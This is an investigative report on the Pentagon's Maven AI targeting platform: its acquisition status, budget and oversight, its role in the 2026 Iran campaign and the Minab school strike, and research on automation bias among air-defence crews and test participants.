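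GAO's *Defense Command and Control* concluded that, six years after launching the effort, the Pentagon had no framework for guiding its spending or measuring its progress. Officials had produced a strategy, an implementation plan, campaign plans and, in October 2024, a list of 12 functions that connected systems should perform. But officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to the effort, and commands kept buying separate systems for similar problems. Indo-Pacific Command, for instance, had a prototype called the Joint Fires Network for sharing targets and planning strikes across the services.

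Central Command also told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting data-sharing tools from a series of Pentagon experiments. Officials from the 18th Airborne Corps said it had processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and they believed better AI could raise that to 5,000. A command that identifies ten times as many targets must do far more checking unless it has good reason to believe that each target needs less.

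Officials from several organizations told GAO they feared becoming locked in to one company, because the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was relying on a particular contractor's AI software in its experiments. GAO didn't name the software, but the description fits Maven. A command that has built its maps, workflows and training around one platform must redo much of that work to change suppliers, so its current supplier can charge more.

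GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework for judging its investments, share the lessons of its experiments and address the main obstacles, such as classification rules that stop commands from sharing data. The Pentagon fully accepted all but the framework, which it accepted in part, arguing that its existing process for managing groups of programmes would provide what GAO wanted. GAO replied that the Pentagon had not yet fully applied that process to command and control. So when the $795 million increase came, the Pentagon could show that commands wanted Maven but had no agreed way to judge whether Maven was serving the wider effort's goals.

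### What program-of-record status adds

In an ordinary programme, somebody first writes down what users need, and senior officials approve the document. A programme office then plans the cost, schedule and testing. Before the software runs on a military network, an authorising official must accept its security risks in writing. The programme gets its own line in the budget and in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, so Congress can see what it costs. The services also start planning for training and upkeep.

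NGA Maven followed something like this path. It became a program of record on 7 November 2023, after what Defense Daily describes as nine intensive months of developing requirements, writing documents and obtaining approvals. Accounts that date Maven's permanent status to 2023 are referring to this programme. The Palantir platform that commanders see on their screens did not have that status, and it acquired the usual arrangements in a different order:

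| Arrangement | Before wide use | After wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Soldiers' requests during exercises; NGA's requirements for its own models | A formal programme for the platform |
| Testing | A contractor's continuous testing during the Scarlet Dragon exercises | Feinberg's promise of "rigorous" standards |
| Security authorisation | NGA as authorising official | Transfer of that role to another office |
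| Budget reporting | Money within a broader command-and-control programme | A dedicated line and a five-year plan |
| Training and upkeep | Classes, and company engineers working beside soldiers | Planning across the services |

Security authorisation is the clearest case of a check that came first. It is less clear whether testing did. NGA began a pilot scheme for accrediting image-analysis models in 2024, and by May 2025 it had accredited two, one of which NGA Maven used. Whitworth did not publish the models' scores. In the same speech he said that nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, but the measure he then gave was the models' speed, which had improved by 80 per cent in a year.

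Emelia Probasco, who studied Scarlet Dragon, told DefenseScoop she worried that becoming a program of record might stifle the innovation that had made Maven popular (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). She said Maven had succeeded because it had so little structure, and that it probably would not have grown as it did if it had become a program of record earlier. She thought the new status mattered mainly as a signal to the services to take training and maintenance seriously.

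Program-of-record status doesn't guarantee good management either. In February 2026 the inspectors general of NGA and the Pentagon finished a joint review of NGA Maven, which had been a program of record for more than two years. According to the public summary in the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), NGA had made significant progress in adopting the technology and supplying it to the commands, but had no formal process for prioritising, standardising or maintaining AI capabilities. The inspectors told NGA to create one, with milestones and a way for users to submit their needs.

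The full version of the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* is classified. Its public entry lists one recommendation, still open, with its text withheld. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the inspectors examined accuracy or, if they did, what they found.

### The Feinberg memo and the September deadline

Four weeks after that review, Feinberg issued a memo changing who runs the Palantir platform. Since 2022 the CDAO had paid for its licences and managed its text-based functions, while NGA built the computer-vision models and handled other imagery work. CSIS reports that the memo gave the Pentagon 30 days to move all oversight of the platform to the CDAO, along with NGA's administrative and support duties. Nothing in the memo appears to take NGA Maven away from NGA, but Manson said in April that she still wanted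 to confirm this.

The authority to certify security went to the office of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Feinberg also ordered officials to move Maven's contracts into the Army's $10 billion agreement. He asked Michael for a plan to speed up the wider command-and-control effort, including a possible permanent home for Maven.

The CDAO's Maven team works within Michael's organization, so one under secretary now oversees the people who run Maven, certifies its security and plans its expansion. This makes it easier to identify who is responsible but less likely that anyone outside the organization will check its decisions, though NGA also had an interest in the outcome when it certified the platform, which displayed NGA's own models.

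Feinberg wrote that program-of-record status would bring "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and make clear who runs Maven and who answers for its performance. The passages DefenseScoop published from the four-page memo don't name a tester, an acceptable error rate or a date for results. The accountability he promised seems to be the kind that applies to any large purchase, where someone must answer for cost, delivery and whether the software works. That could help an investigator find out why a label was wrong, but the commander remains responsible for ordering a strike.

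A former senior defence official asked what Maven will become once it is permanent. It could remain a tool for sharing information and building a common picture of the battlefield, or become the platform through which commands direct their forces. The official called these "two fundamentally different things" and said that in the second case commands might conduct targeting on Maven itself, instead of generating possible targets there and handing them to people for review. Stanley's demonstration, which ended with a strike order, suggests that the two uses already overlap.

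In late summer 2026 Colonel Molly Solsbury, an Army intelligence officer who had served in special operations and commanded a military intelligence brigade, became the CDAO's new Maven programme director. When DefenseScoop asked about the programme's progress, an official replied that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options" (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). That seems inconsistent with Feinberg's decision in March, which had supposedly settled the programme's form. Officials had also raised the idea of a larger command-and-control office that would absorb Maven and itself become the program of record.

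It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon met the 30 September deadline. Mazol and Stanley spoke about Maven at length eight days before the deadline, but Harper's report of the event mentions the transition only as something Feinberg had ordered. On 20 October Vincent reported the Marine Corps' new licences without saying whether Maven had become a program of record. The Pentagon, Palantir and the Marine Corps did not immediately answer her questions about the expansion, including what it cost. The memo allowed Michael's office to change the timetable if a step in the transition threatened to delay delivery of Maven to the forces. Officials may have finished on time without announcing it, but the Marine Corps' expansion shows only that the number of users kept growing.

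### One budget request, two figures

Reports on the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, give either $1.5 billion or $2.3 billion for Maven. Both figures are correct but cover different things.

The smaller one comes from a budget line called Mission Command Applications. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for more than $2 billion for that line, including more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven. Another $60 million would pay for a browser-based command centre for users with poor connections. The line also covers engineering, cloud computing and payments to other companies that build applications for Maven.

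Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* shows that the $2.3 billion covers both Maven and the Joint Fires Network. It almost certainly includes the $1.5 billion. The Joint Fires Network probably accounts for much of the difference between the $2.3 billion and the $2 billion line, although the Pentagon's summary doesn't give separate figures for the two.

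ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system*, a repost of a SpaceNews article, spreads the $2.3 billion over five years, which doesn't fit the budget documents. The Pentagon plans to request more than $1.9 billion for Mission Command Applications each year from 2028 to 2031, which would bring the five-year total for that line alone to over $9.5 billion.

The same line was about $103 million in 2025 and $240 million in 2026, so the request is more than eight times the 2026 figure. Officials attributed the increase to Maven's change from a "rapidly deployed product" to a program of record. The one-year request for Maven access exceeds the $1.3 billion ceiling of the 2024 contract, which gives the Pentagon a reason to buy through the Army's bigger agreement. Congress decides how much of the request to grant, and a separate budget line will make Maven's cost much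 easier for it to follow. In the same documents, officials wrote that the money would "establish rigorous testing and evaluation standards", so they were still describing as future work what Feinberg had promised in March.

### Intelligence reports without an analyst

In June 2025 Whitworth told a Washington conference that NGA was already circulating intelligence products that no person had touched. "No human hands actually participate," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. The agency had designed a label for these products that reads "machine-generated GEOINT". GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence, which comes from imagery and location data. Software fills in a grid on the label to show whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product, or did both.

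Whitworth wanted the label so that commanders, the defense secretary and the president would know what they were reading and could ask more questions. This is sensible because checked and unchecked entries can look alike on a merged map, but the label helps only if it stays with the information. NGA would not release the template, and it isn't clear whether a Maven user who sees a machine-generated detection on the map also sees the warning.

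In the same talk, he said a model might need to be "humble enough" to accept that a person has to check its work in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. He also wanted experienced analysts to keep training the models.

Later reports got the timing wrong. In March 2026 Tom's Hardware used the "no human hands" quotation to describe a plan for Maven to start sending fully machine-generated intelligence to commanders by June 2026. Such products were already in circulation when Whitworth made the remark, a year before that date. Hvylya's *From Seabed to Space* summarises a WIRED investigation in which Manson has since confirmed that NGA produces them for American decision-makers. NGA has not published how many it sends out, how often they are wrong, or how many contribute to a target folder.

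### The Pentagon's case for speed

Stanley argues that delay is dangerous. "The way we've always done it is the most risky course of action," he said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. He said commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now receive them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. Buying software can take 18 months from the first announcement to permission to run it on a military network, and he called the approvals near the end of that process a bottleneck. His office is testing AI tools to speed them up.

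GAO, which has no stake in selling Maven, accepted much of this. Its auditors described analysts copying data by hand from one system to another, and agreed that this makes it harder for commanders to decide at the pace they need. If an enemy missile launcher moves every half hour, an accurate report of its position that takes an hour to arrive is useless, and the people within the missile's range remain at risk.

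Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took the argument further in his January 2026 AI strategy, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). The strategy treated testing requirements as possible "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board could waive. Hegseth had already cut the staff of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, by about half.

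The case for speed is strong for copying data and getting signatures, where delay adds little, but much weaker for testing. Every command that installs the software takes on its unmeasured error rate, and faster targeting leaves less time to notice each mistake. Commands used Maven throughout the almost two years between the May 2024 contract and Feinberg's memo, and testers could have measured its accuracy in each theatre during that time without withdrawing it. They may have done so in secret. If they did, Feinberg could have cited the results in March 2026 but chose to promise standards instead.

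## The Iran campaign and the Minab school strike

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026, nine days before Feinberg promised "rigorous" testing standards for Maven. Central Command ran the campaign under Admiral Brad Cooper. On the first morning, at least two missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound, and the military's main target database still listed it as a naval facility.

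### What Maven did in the campaign

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them. The New Indian Express paraphrases Cooper as saying that AI systems helped his staff get through vast quantities of information quickly, but that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

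Both accounts can be true, because Cooper described who gives the order and the other officials described how targets reached the top of the list.

Reports disagree more about the role of Claude, Anthropic's large language model, which Palantir had built into Maven. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both may be describing the same output, since the press uses the word "target" loosely.

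### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, Hindustan Times reports, or about one every 86 seconds on average. Spending 30 minutes checking each of 1,000 targets would take 500 person-hours, equivalent to about 63 people each working an eight-hour shift.

Many of the targets were on file before the war, so staff did not have to do all their checking at the pace of the strikes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Central Command keeps a target list that the United States has compiled over decades, and that reviewers check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post, reports that hundreds of locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack.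 In September, sources told Bloomberg that the collapse of talks with Iran had left staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express.

The number of reviewers needed therefore depends on how long each check takes and how many days staff have to do the work. For 1,000 targets, with one person checking each, the number on duty at any moment (rounded up) would be:

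| Time spent on each target | Work spread over 1 day | Over 3 days | Over 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 167 | 56 | 12 |

Central Command has not published how long its staff spent reviewing the files. A large headquarters could easily find enough people to review every file for half an hour, even in the last day. Studying every site again, with new imagery and other intelligence, would have been much harder. When the United States set out in 2017 to update several thousand old target records in North Korea, the work took more than a year, according to *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times.

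Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack on Minab hit the school and 12 structures in the compound next to it. If the command counted all 13 buildings as one target, a reviewer with 30 minutes had a little over two minutes for each building.

The usual figure for the longer campaign is about 13,000 targets over 38 days, or some 340 a day, about a third of the opening pace. Cooper told the Senate in May that his command had one active investigation into civilian casualties "from the 13,629 munitions" (Hernandez, 2026, *US military still probing deadly attack on Iranian girls' school*). If both totals are right, almost every target was hit by only one weapon, but at least two hit the school, so the 13,000 may be a count of weapons or aimpoints.

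Cooper's single investigation doesn't rule out civilian harm from the other munitions. A senator asked him about a report in which The New York Times had verified damage to 22 schools during the war. He replied that the Pentagon had not investigated those claims and that he would be happy to look at each incident.

### The strike and the number of dead

Children were in class when the war began. Teachers told them to go home and started calling their parents, many of whom later said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the first missile. Airwars (2026) collected these accounts from Iranian and foreign media. A teacher who survived put the first explosion at about 11:16 and the next less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said the principal had moved a group of pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit the same area.

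Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes three strikes, while Bloomberg's sources counted two. The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships. The United States is the only country in the war known to operate it. No aircrew flies over the target before a ship launches a Tomahawk, so there was one less chance, late in the process, for someone to see that the schoolyard was full of children.

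The counts of the dead vary, partly because of what they include:

| Who gave the count | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as The Guardian quoted them in the first days | 168 | No separate figure |
| Iranian state media, in later American reports | 182 | 168 |
| Amnesty International, March | 168 | More than 100 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
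| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |
| US government | None published | None published |

The figure of 168 children is probably a mistake. The prosecutor said in April that detailed investigation had reduced an earlier total of 168 dead, including adults, to 156. His total includes a six-month-old fetus. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Amnesty later adopted the prosecutor's figures of 156 dead, including 120 children.

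Airwars has the best-supported count because it names all 157 people and lists the children by age, none older than 13. Further down, the same record still gives Airwars's earlier minimum of 152.

The Minab school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, and the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted an Iranian-American journalist, Banafsheh Zand, who distrusted the Iranian figures and asked what 65 boys would be doing in a girls' school. Caution was reasonable then, because the figures came only from the Iranian authorities.

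### What the government has confirmed

On 4 March the military showed reporters a map of its strikes in Iran that marked Minab's location without naming the city, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. AP (2026) reported that by July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings, even though the military had evidence of what had happened almost immediately.

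The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. An American official told CNN that the delay came from a need to examine failures going back years, Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. President Trump said in July that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces "is possible" as an explanation, and that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. The findings were still unpublished in late September.

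Everything else about the causes comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. The Washington Post (2026) reported on 11 March that the strike was probably the result of an intelligence error, and The New York Times reported the same day that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault. Bloomberg published the fullest account in September. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, it drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, some of whom had taken part in the Pentagon's inquiry. These reports agree that the target record was years out of date but are less clear about what people did with it in the last days before the war.

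### From naval compound to school

In satellite images from 2013, the school building and the base were in one compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite branch of Iran's military. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News. Bloomberg dates the walls and entrances to about 2017. Commercial images from 2018 showed brightly painted structures, a football field and places for children to assemble. The school also had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

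In 2019 an American intelligence analyst studying possible targets noticed the changes and noted them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached a commander. The New York Times had earlier reported that the analyst also told one other person. Over the following years people reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database.

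By February 2026 targeting officials were using imagery about seven years old. The Free Press Journal, citing Bloomberg's account of New York Times reporting, reports that this imagery didn't show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the dates, because a seven-year-old image would come from about 2019, when the walls had stood for two or three years and the football field was already visible in commercial pictures. The image may have been older than people remember or too coarse to show the school, or it may have shown the school without anyone recognising it.

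A newer image might have saved the school if the one used was out of date, but it might have changed nothing if the image already showed a playground and an analyst took it for part of a naval base. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. This makes it somewhat more likely that the image was out of date.

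### MIDB and MARS

The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s. The Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for it, and people often have to enter its data by hand. In 2020 GAO described its "long-standing deficiencies" and judged it unable to meet current needs. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which the Joint Staff revised in April 2026 and has not published, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for installations, forces and population centres.

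MIDB also serves as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, so one wrong entry can affect both. If MIDB records a school as a naval facility, the school can end up on a target list and be left off the no-strike list that should have protected it.

MARS, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, is meant to replace MIDB and automate more of the work. Both systems are in use, but the full move to MARS is years behind schedule, and authoritative target data still depends on MIDB. At least two of the tools analysts use to record remarks about imagery have historically had no connection to the official database. Finishing MARS would have helped in this case only if someone had also connected it to the tool that held the analyst's remark.

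American forces have had trouble before with outdated target records in places they were not watching closely. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. The New York Times reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and had not treated Iran's navy as a top priority. The president later made that navy a main target of the war.

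Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, blames neglect of the targeting profession as well as the databases. In remarks that The Decoder summarises, he said that targeting declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

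### The last checks before the strike

Central Command staff had some warning that the records were old, because the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated information. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders had approved some strikes despite the alerts, and two of them said the reason was "expediency". Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening sites first, and the fixed sites went largely unverified. That order makes sense if the aim is to protect American forces, since missile launchers move, but a building's use can also change.

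An alert about a record's age also gives little information about the place itself. If many of the opening targets had ten-year-old records, they would have carried the same alert, and the school's would not have stood out. Commanders could have told staff to recheck every such target or dropped some from the first day's strikes, but they seem to have done neither for the school.

Public reporting hasn't settled whether anyone vetted the site. Vetting, still optional under the revised doctrine, would include reviewing new imagery and any disagreement about what the target is, so it was the step most likely to bring up the analyst's remark. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". The Los Angeles Times writes that Central Command vetted targets in the run-up to the war. The Decoder, summarising the same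 report, says it is still unclear whether the command started the formal vetting process.

If the command skipped vetting, it could make vetting compulsory for fixed targets with old records. But if the school went through vetting and was approved as a target, requiring the same check might well produce the same result.

Senator Kaine of Virginia (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst had raised concerns. If he meant "revalidated" in the military sense, the repeated validation is weak evidence that the target was correctly identified, because a validation board takes the intelligence largely as given and would approve a site listed as a naval facility every time. Kaine also asked what formal procedure an analyst has for reporting a doubt about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards.

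The New Indian Express reported that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders reviewed the proposed target, and that confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. Several reviewers give much less protection than their number suggests if they all rely on the same record. Suppose five people each have an even chance of missing an error. The chance that all five miss it is about 3 per cent if they investigate independently, but close to 50 per cent if they all read the same database entry.

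The command's civilian-harm team, which might have asked different questions about the site, did not review it. The Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one. Albergotti writes that reviewers who noticed an anomaly could also have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry found some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven during this period because they expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. In a reply relayed by Hindustan Times, Palantir said that it was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake.

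### How much the software mattered

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists. Much of the evidence supports this view. The record was wrong several years before Central Command had Maven. The compound was a fixed site of the kind planners select in advance, whereas Albergotti writes that the military's AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role and points to the outdated data. On this account, more AI would have helped, because a program that searched the web or compared satellite images could have found the school.

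That last argument also counts against the way the command used Maven. Central Command already had software that combined more than 150 inputs, and the school still ended up as a target. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that can "re-review underlying intelligence" for factors that would disqualify a target, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. If those functions were new, Maven probably couldn't do in February what some of the staff were counting on it to do. People who think the software has checked a record's age have less reason to check it themselves than people who know that nobody has, and they may take the absence of a warning to mean that the record is sound.

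The evidence for this second reading is thinner. Anyone with commercial satellite images can confirm that the site changed, while the claim about overreliance comes from anonymous accounts of an unpublished inquiry. Those accounts describe what staff expected, but they don't establish that Central Command once had a manual check for old records and dropped it because of Maven.

Bloomberg's point about speed is also less direct than it seems. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that preparing proposed target lists used to take staff hours, and that Maven helped condense much of that work into minutes. The example given is assessing whether each target fits the operation's objectives. That is part of validation, and saving time on it could in principle have left staff more time to check whether the intelligence was right.

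Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts are also hard to reconcile. Bloomberg's sources say staff expected software to warn them about old data, while CNN's say software did warn people and commanders went ahead. The two groups may have been using different programs. CNN places the alerts in the databases and the target-development platform, and public reports don't establish whether they also appeared in Maven. If they didn't, a second warning was lost between systems, much as the analyst's remark was. If they did, the commanders' decision to go ahead explains more of what happened than trust in the software does.

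The old record, which Maven did not create, was the basic cause. Misplaced trust in Maven probably made the error less likely to be noticed, although only the unpublished inquiry could show by how much. Both explanations give too little weight to the order for an overwhelming assault on the first day, which set the number of targets and left only days to finish the list. Maven may have contributed mainly by making such an order practicable. A staff that needed hours for work that now takes minutes might have had to start with fewer targets, though it is unknown whether the school would have been among them.

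### Changes to Maven and to target review

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of another Bloomberg report from September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has added more publicly available information, such as maps and websites, and tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike. Zee News reports that the new functions have already found some anomalies.

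In late June the Pentagon also introduced a project that uses AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to look for targeting errors. Specialists hope for a check that would compare target records with a public service such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The doctrine revised in April directs combatant commands to set guidance for limiting civilian injuries and to consider criteria for positively identifying a target. It also calls on everyone in targeting to share standardised data instead of relying on local databases, but acknowledges that no single system yet makes this possible.

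These changes directly address the failure at Minab. A comparison with public sources would have had a good chance of identifying the school, which had its own website. It would be less likely to identify a newly opened clinic or families sheltering in an empty barracks, because there may be no trace of them online.

Maven still can't correct the official databases. If it flags a mislabeled school and an analyst agrees, someone must change the entry in MIDB. Until then, any command or program that draws directly from MIDB will keep getting the old label. People had spotted the error at Minab in 2019, but the correction did not reach MIDB.

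Flags also help only if people act on them, and commanders had set aside the earlier alerts. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are really civilian sites, and that a new check catches eight of them but also raises a false alarm on one in ten of the other 990. Staff would receive 107 flags, eight of them real. Reviewing each for half an hour would take only about 54 hours. But reviewers would dismiss about a dozen false alarms for every real one, and could easily start dismissing flags out of habit. The other two civilian sites would carry no flag, and staff who treated a missing flag as clearance would repeat the mistake that investigators reportedly found at Central Command.

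Those rates are invented, because Central Command has published no real ones. "Some anomalies" could mean three serious errors or 300 trivial ones, and nobody outside the command knows how many errors the check missed. A fair test would mix old records of sites that have since changed use, such as the one for Minab, with records that are still correct, and count how many of the outdated ones Maven catches.

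The people making these changes may also lack part of the evidence. Cohen reports that analysts completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week of the strike, and that these indicated the United States was responsible. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. An American official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, but CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead together. The sources also said Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviewing the service members involved, so that only a handful of officers could see it while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran.

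## Do people catch a machine's errors under time pressure?

We can't tell from the Minab strike alone whether the staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence beforehand were unusually careless or behaved as most people do with software that is usually right. Air-defence crews have a longer record, because they have worked with automated recommendations since the 1980s and often have very little time to accept or reject one. Researchers have also recently run experiments in which cadets, soldiers and civilians take advice from a machine that is sometimes wrong.

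### Patriot and Aegis

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and guide their own missiles to hit them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the two and finds that they have very similar automation settings. At the lowest setting, operators identify each radar track themselves from its position, speed, electronic emissions and answer to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. At higher settings, the system identifies the track or picks out threats for an operator to engage. At the highest, it fires by itself unless somebody stops it.

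Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile-defence system because crews have very little time to respond once a ballistic missile appears. Critics said Patriot training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews little reason to doubt it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft that the system had misclassified, killing three people. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, traced the accidents to a series of human and machine failures. It criticised the displays, the software and the Army's approach to operating the system.

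In some of these accidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a soldier confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified track. Maven also depends on a person to confirm what the software proposes. The Patriot crews had the authority to refuse, but their training and the default setting had led them to react quickly and trust the system.

Navy doctrine gives the crew a larger part. Several qualified sailors help to identify a track, and they can do the work by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to get aircraft close to any contact that did not answer. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the manual required them to assume the contact was an enemy, even though the equipment might be at fault.

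In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had warnings of an attack that weekend, reported a descending military aircraft. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing them. More trust in the machine might have saved the airliner, unlike over Iraq, where less trust might have saved the aircraft.

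A more recent accident fits neither pattern. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired at two American fighters flying back to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed an F/A-18 just after its crew ejected, and the other missed a second jet by one or two plane-lengths. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports the Navy investigation's finding that IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both were working. The jets appeared on the ship's screens as unknown instead of friendly. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who took over after a shift change did not know that IFF was faulty, but that "multiple data points" showed the jets were friendly. The officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after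 the first report of the engagement.

The Gettysburg's crew took the lack of a friendly signal as information about the aircraft, but broken equipment was the cause. Central Command's staff may have misread the lack of a warning from Maven about old records in the same way. In its summary of the investigation, the Department of War also blames a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for crew members challenging one another's mistakes.

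These accidents show that defaults, drills and doctrine affect how far a crew relies on a machine. They don't show that the Navy's approach is safer than the Army's, because nobody has published how often crews of either system decided correctly. Air-defence crews hurry because a missile may be about to hit them, whereas a staff choosing fixed targets for a campaign usually works to a deadline that its own commanders set and can move.

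### Wrong advice about an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simplified version of an air-defence operator's task. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds of 10 or 7 seconds each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

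Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after hearing from an adviser. When the adviser was an AI, people who knew least about AI changed about 20 per cent of their answers, those with a moderate background in AI changed 25 per cent, and those with the most changed 16 per cent. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it, and further knowledge less willing.

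Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, however, since the adviser was often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, even with no time limit. That is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Participants deferred slightly more in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both a shorter time limit and a more obscured aircraft.

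In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured errors more directly. In May 2025, they gave the same test to 236 Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the study's statistical model estimates the rate at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

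Military training may explain the difference, but other explanations are possible. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. They also took the test three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many people. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but it can't separate the effect of training from that of other differences between cadets and civilians. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

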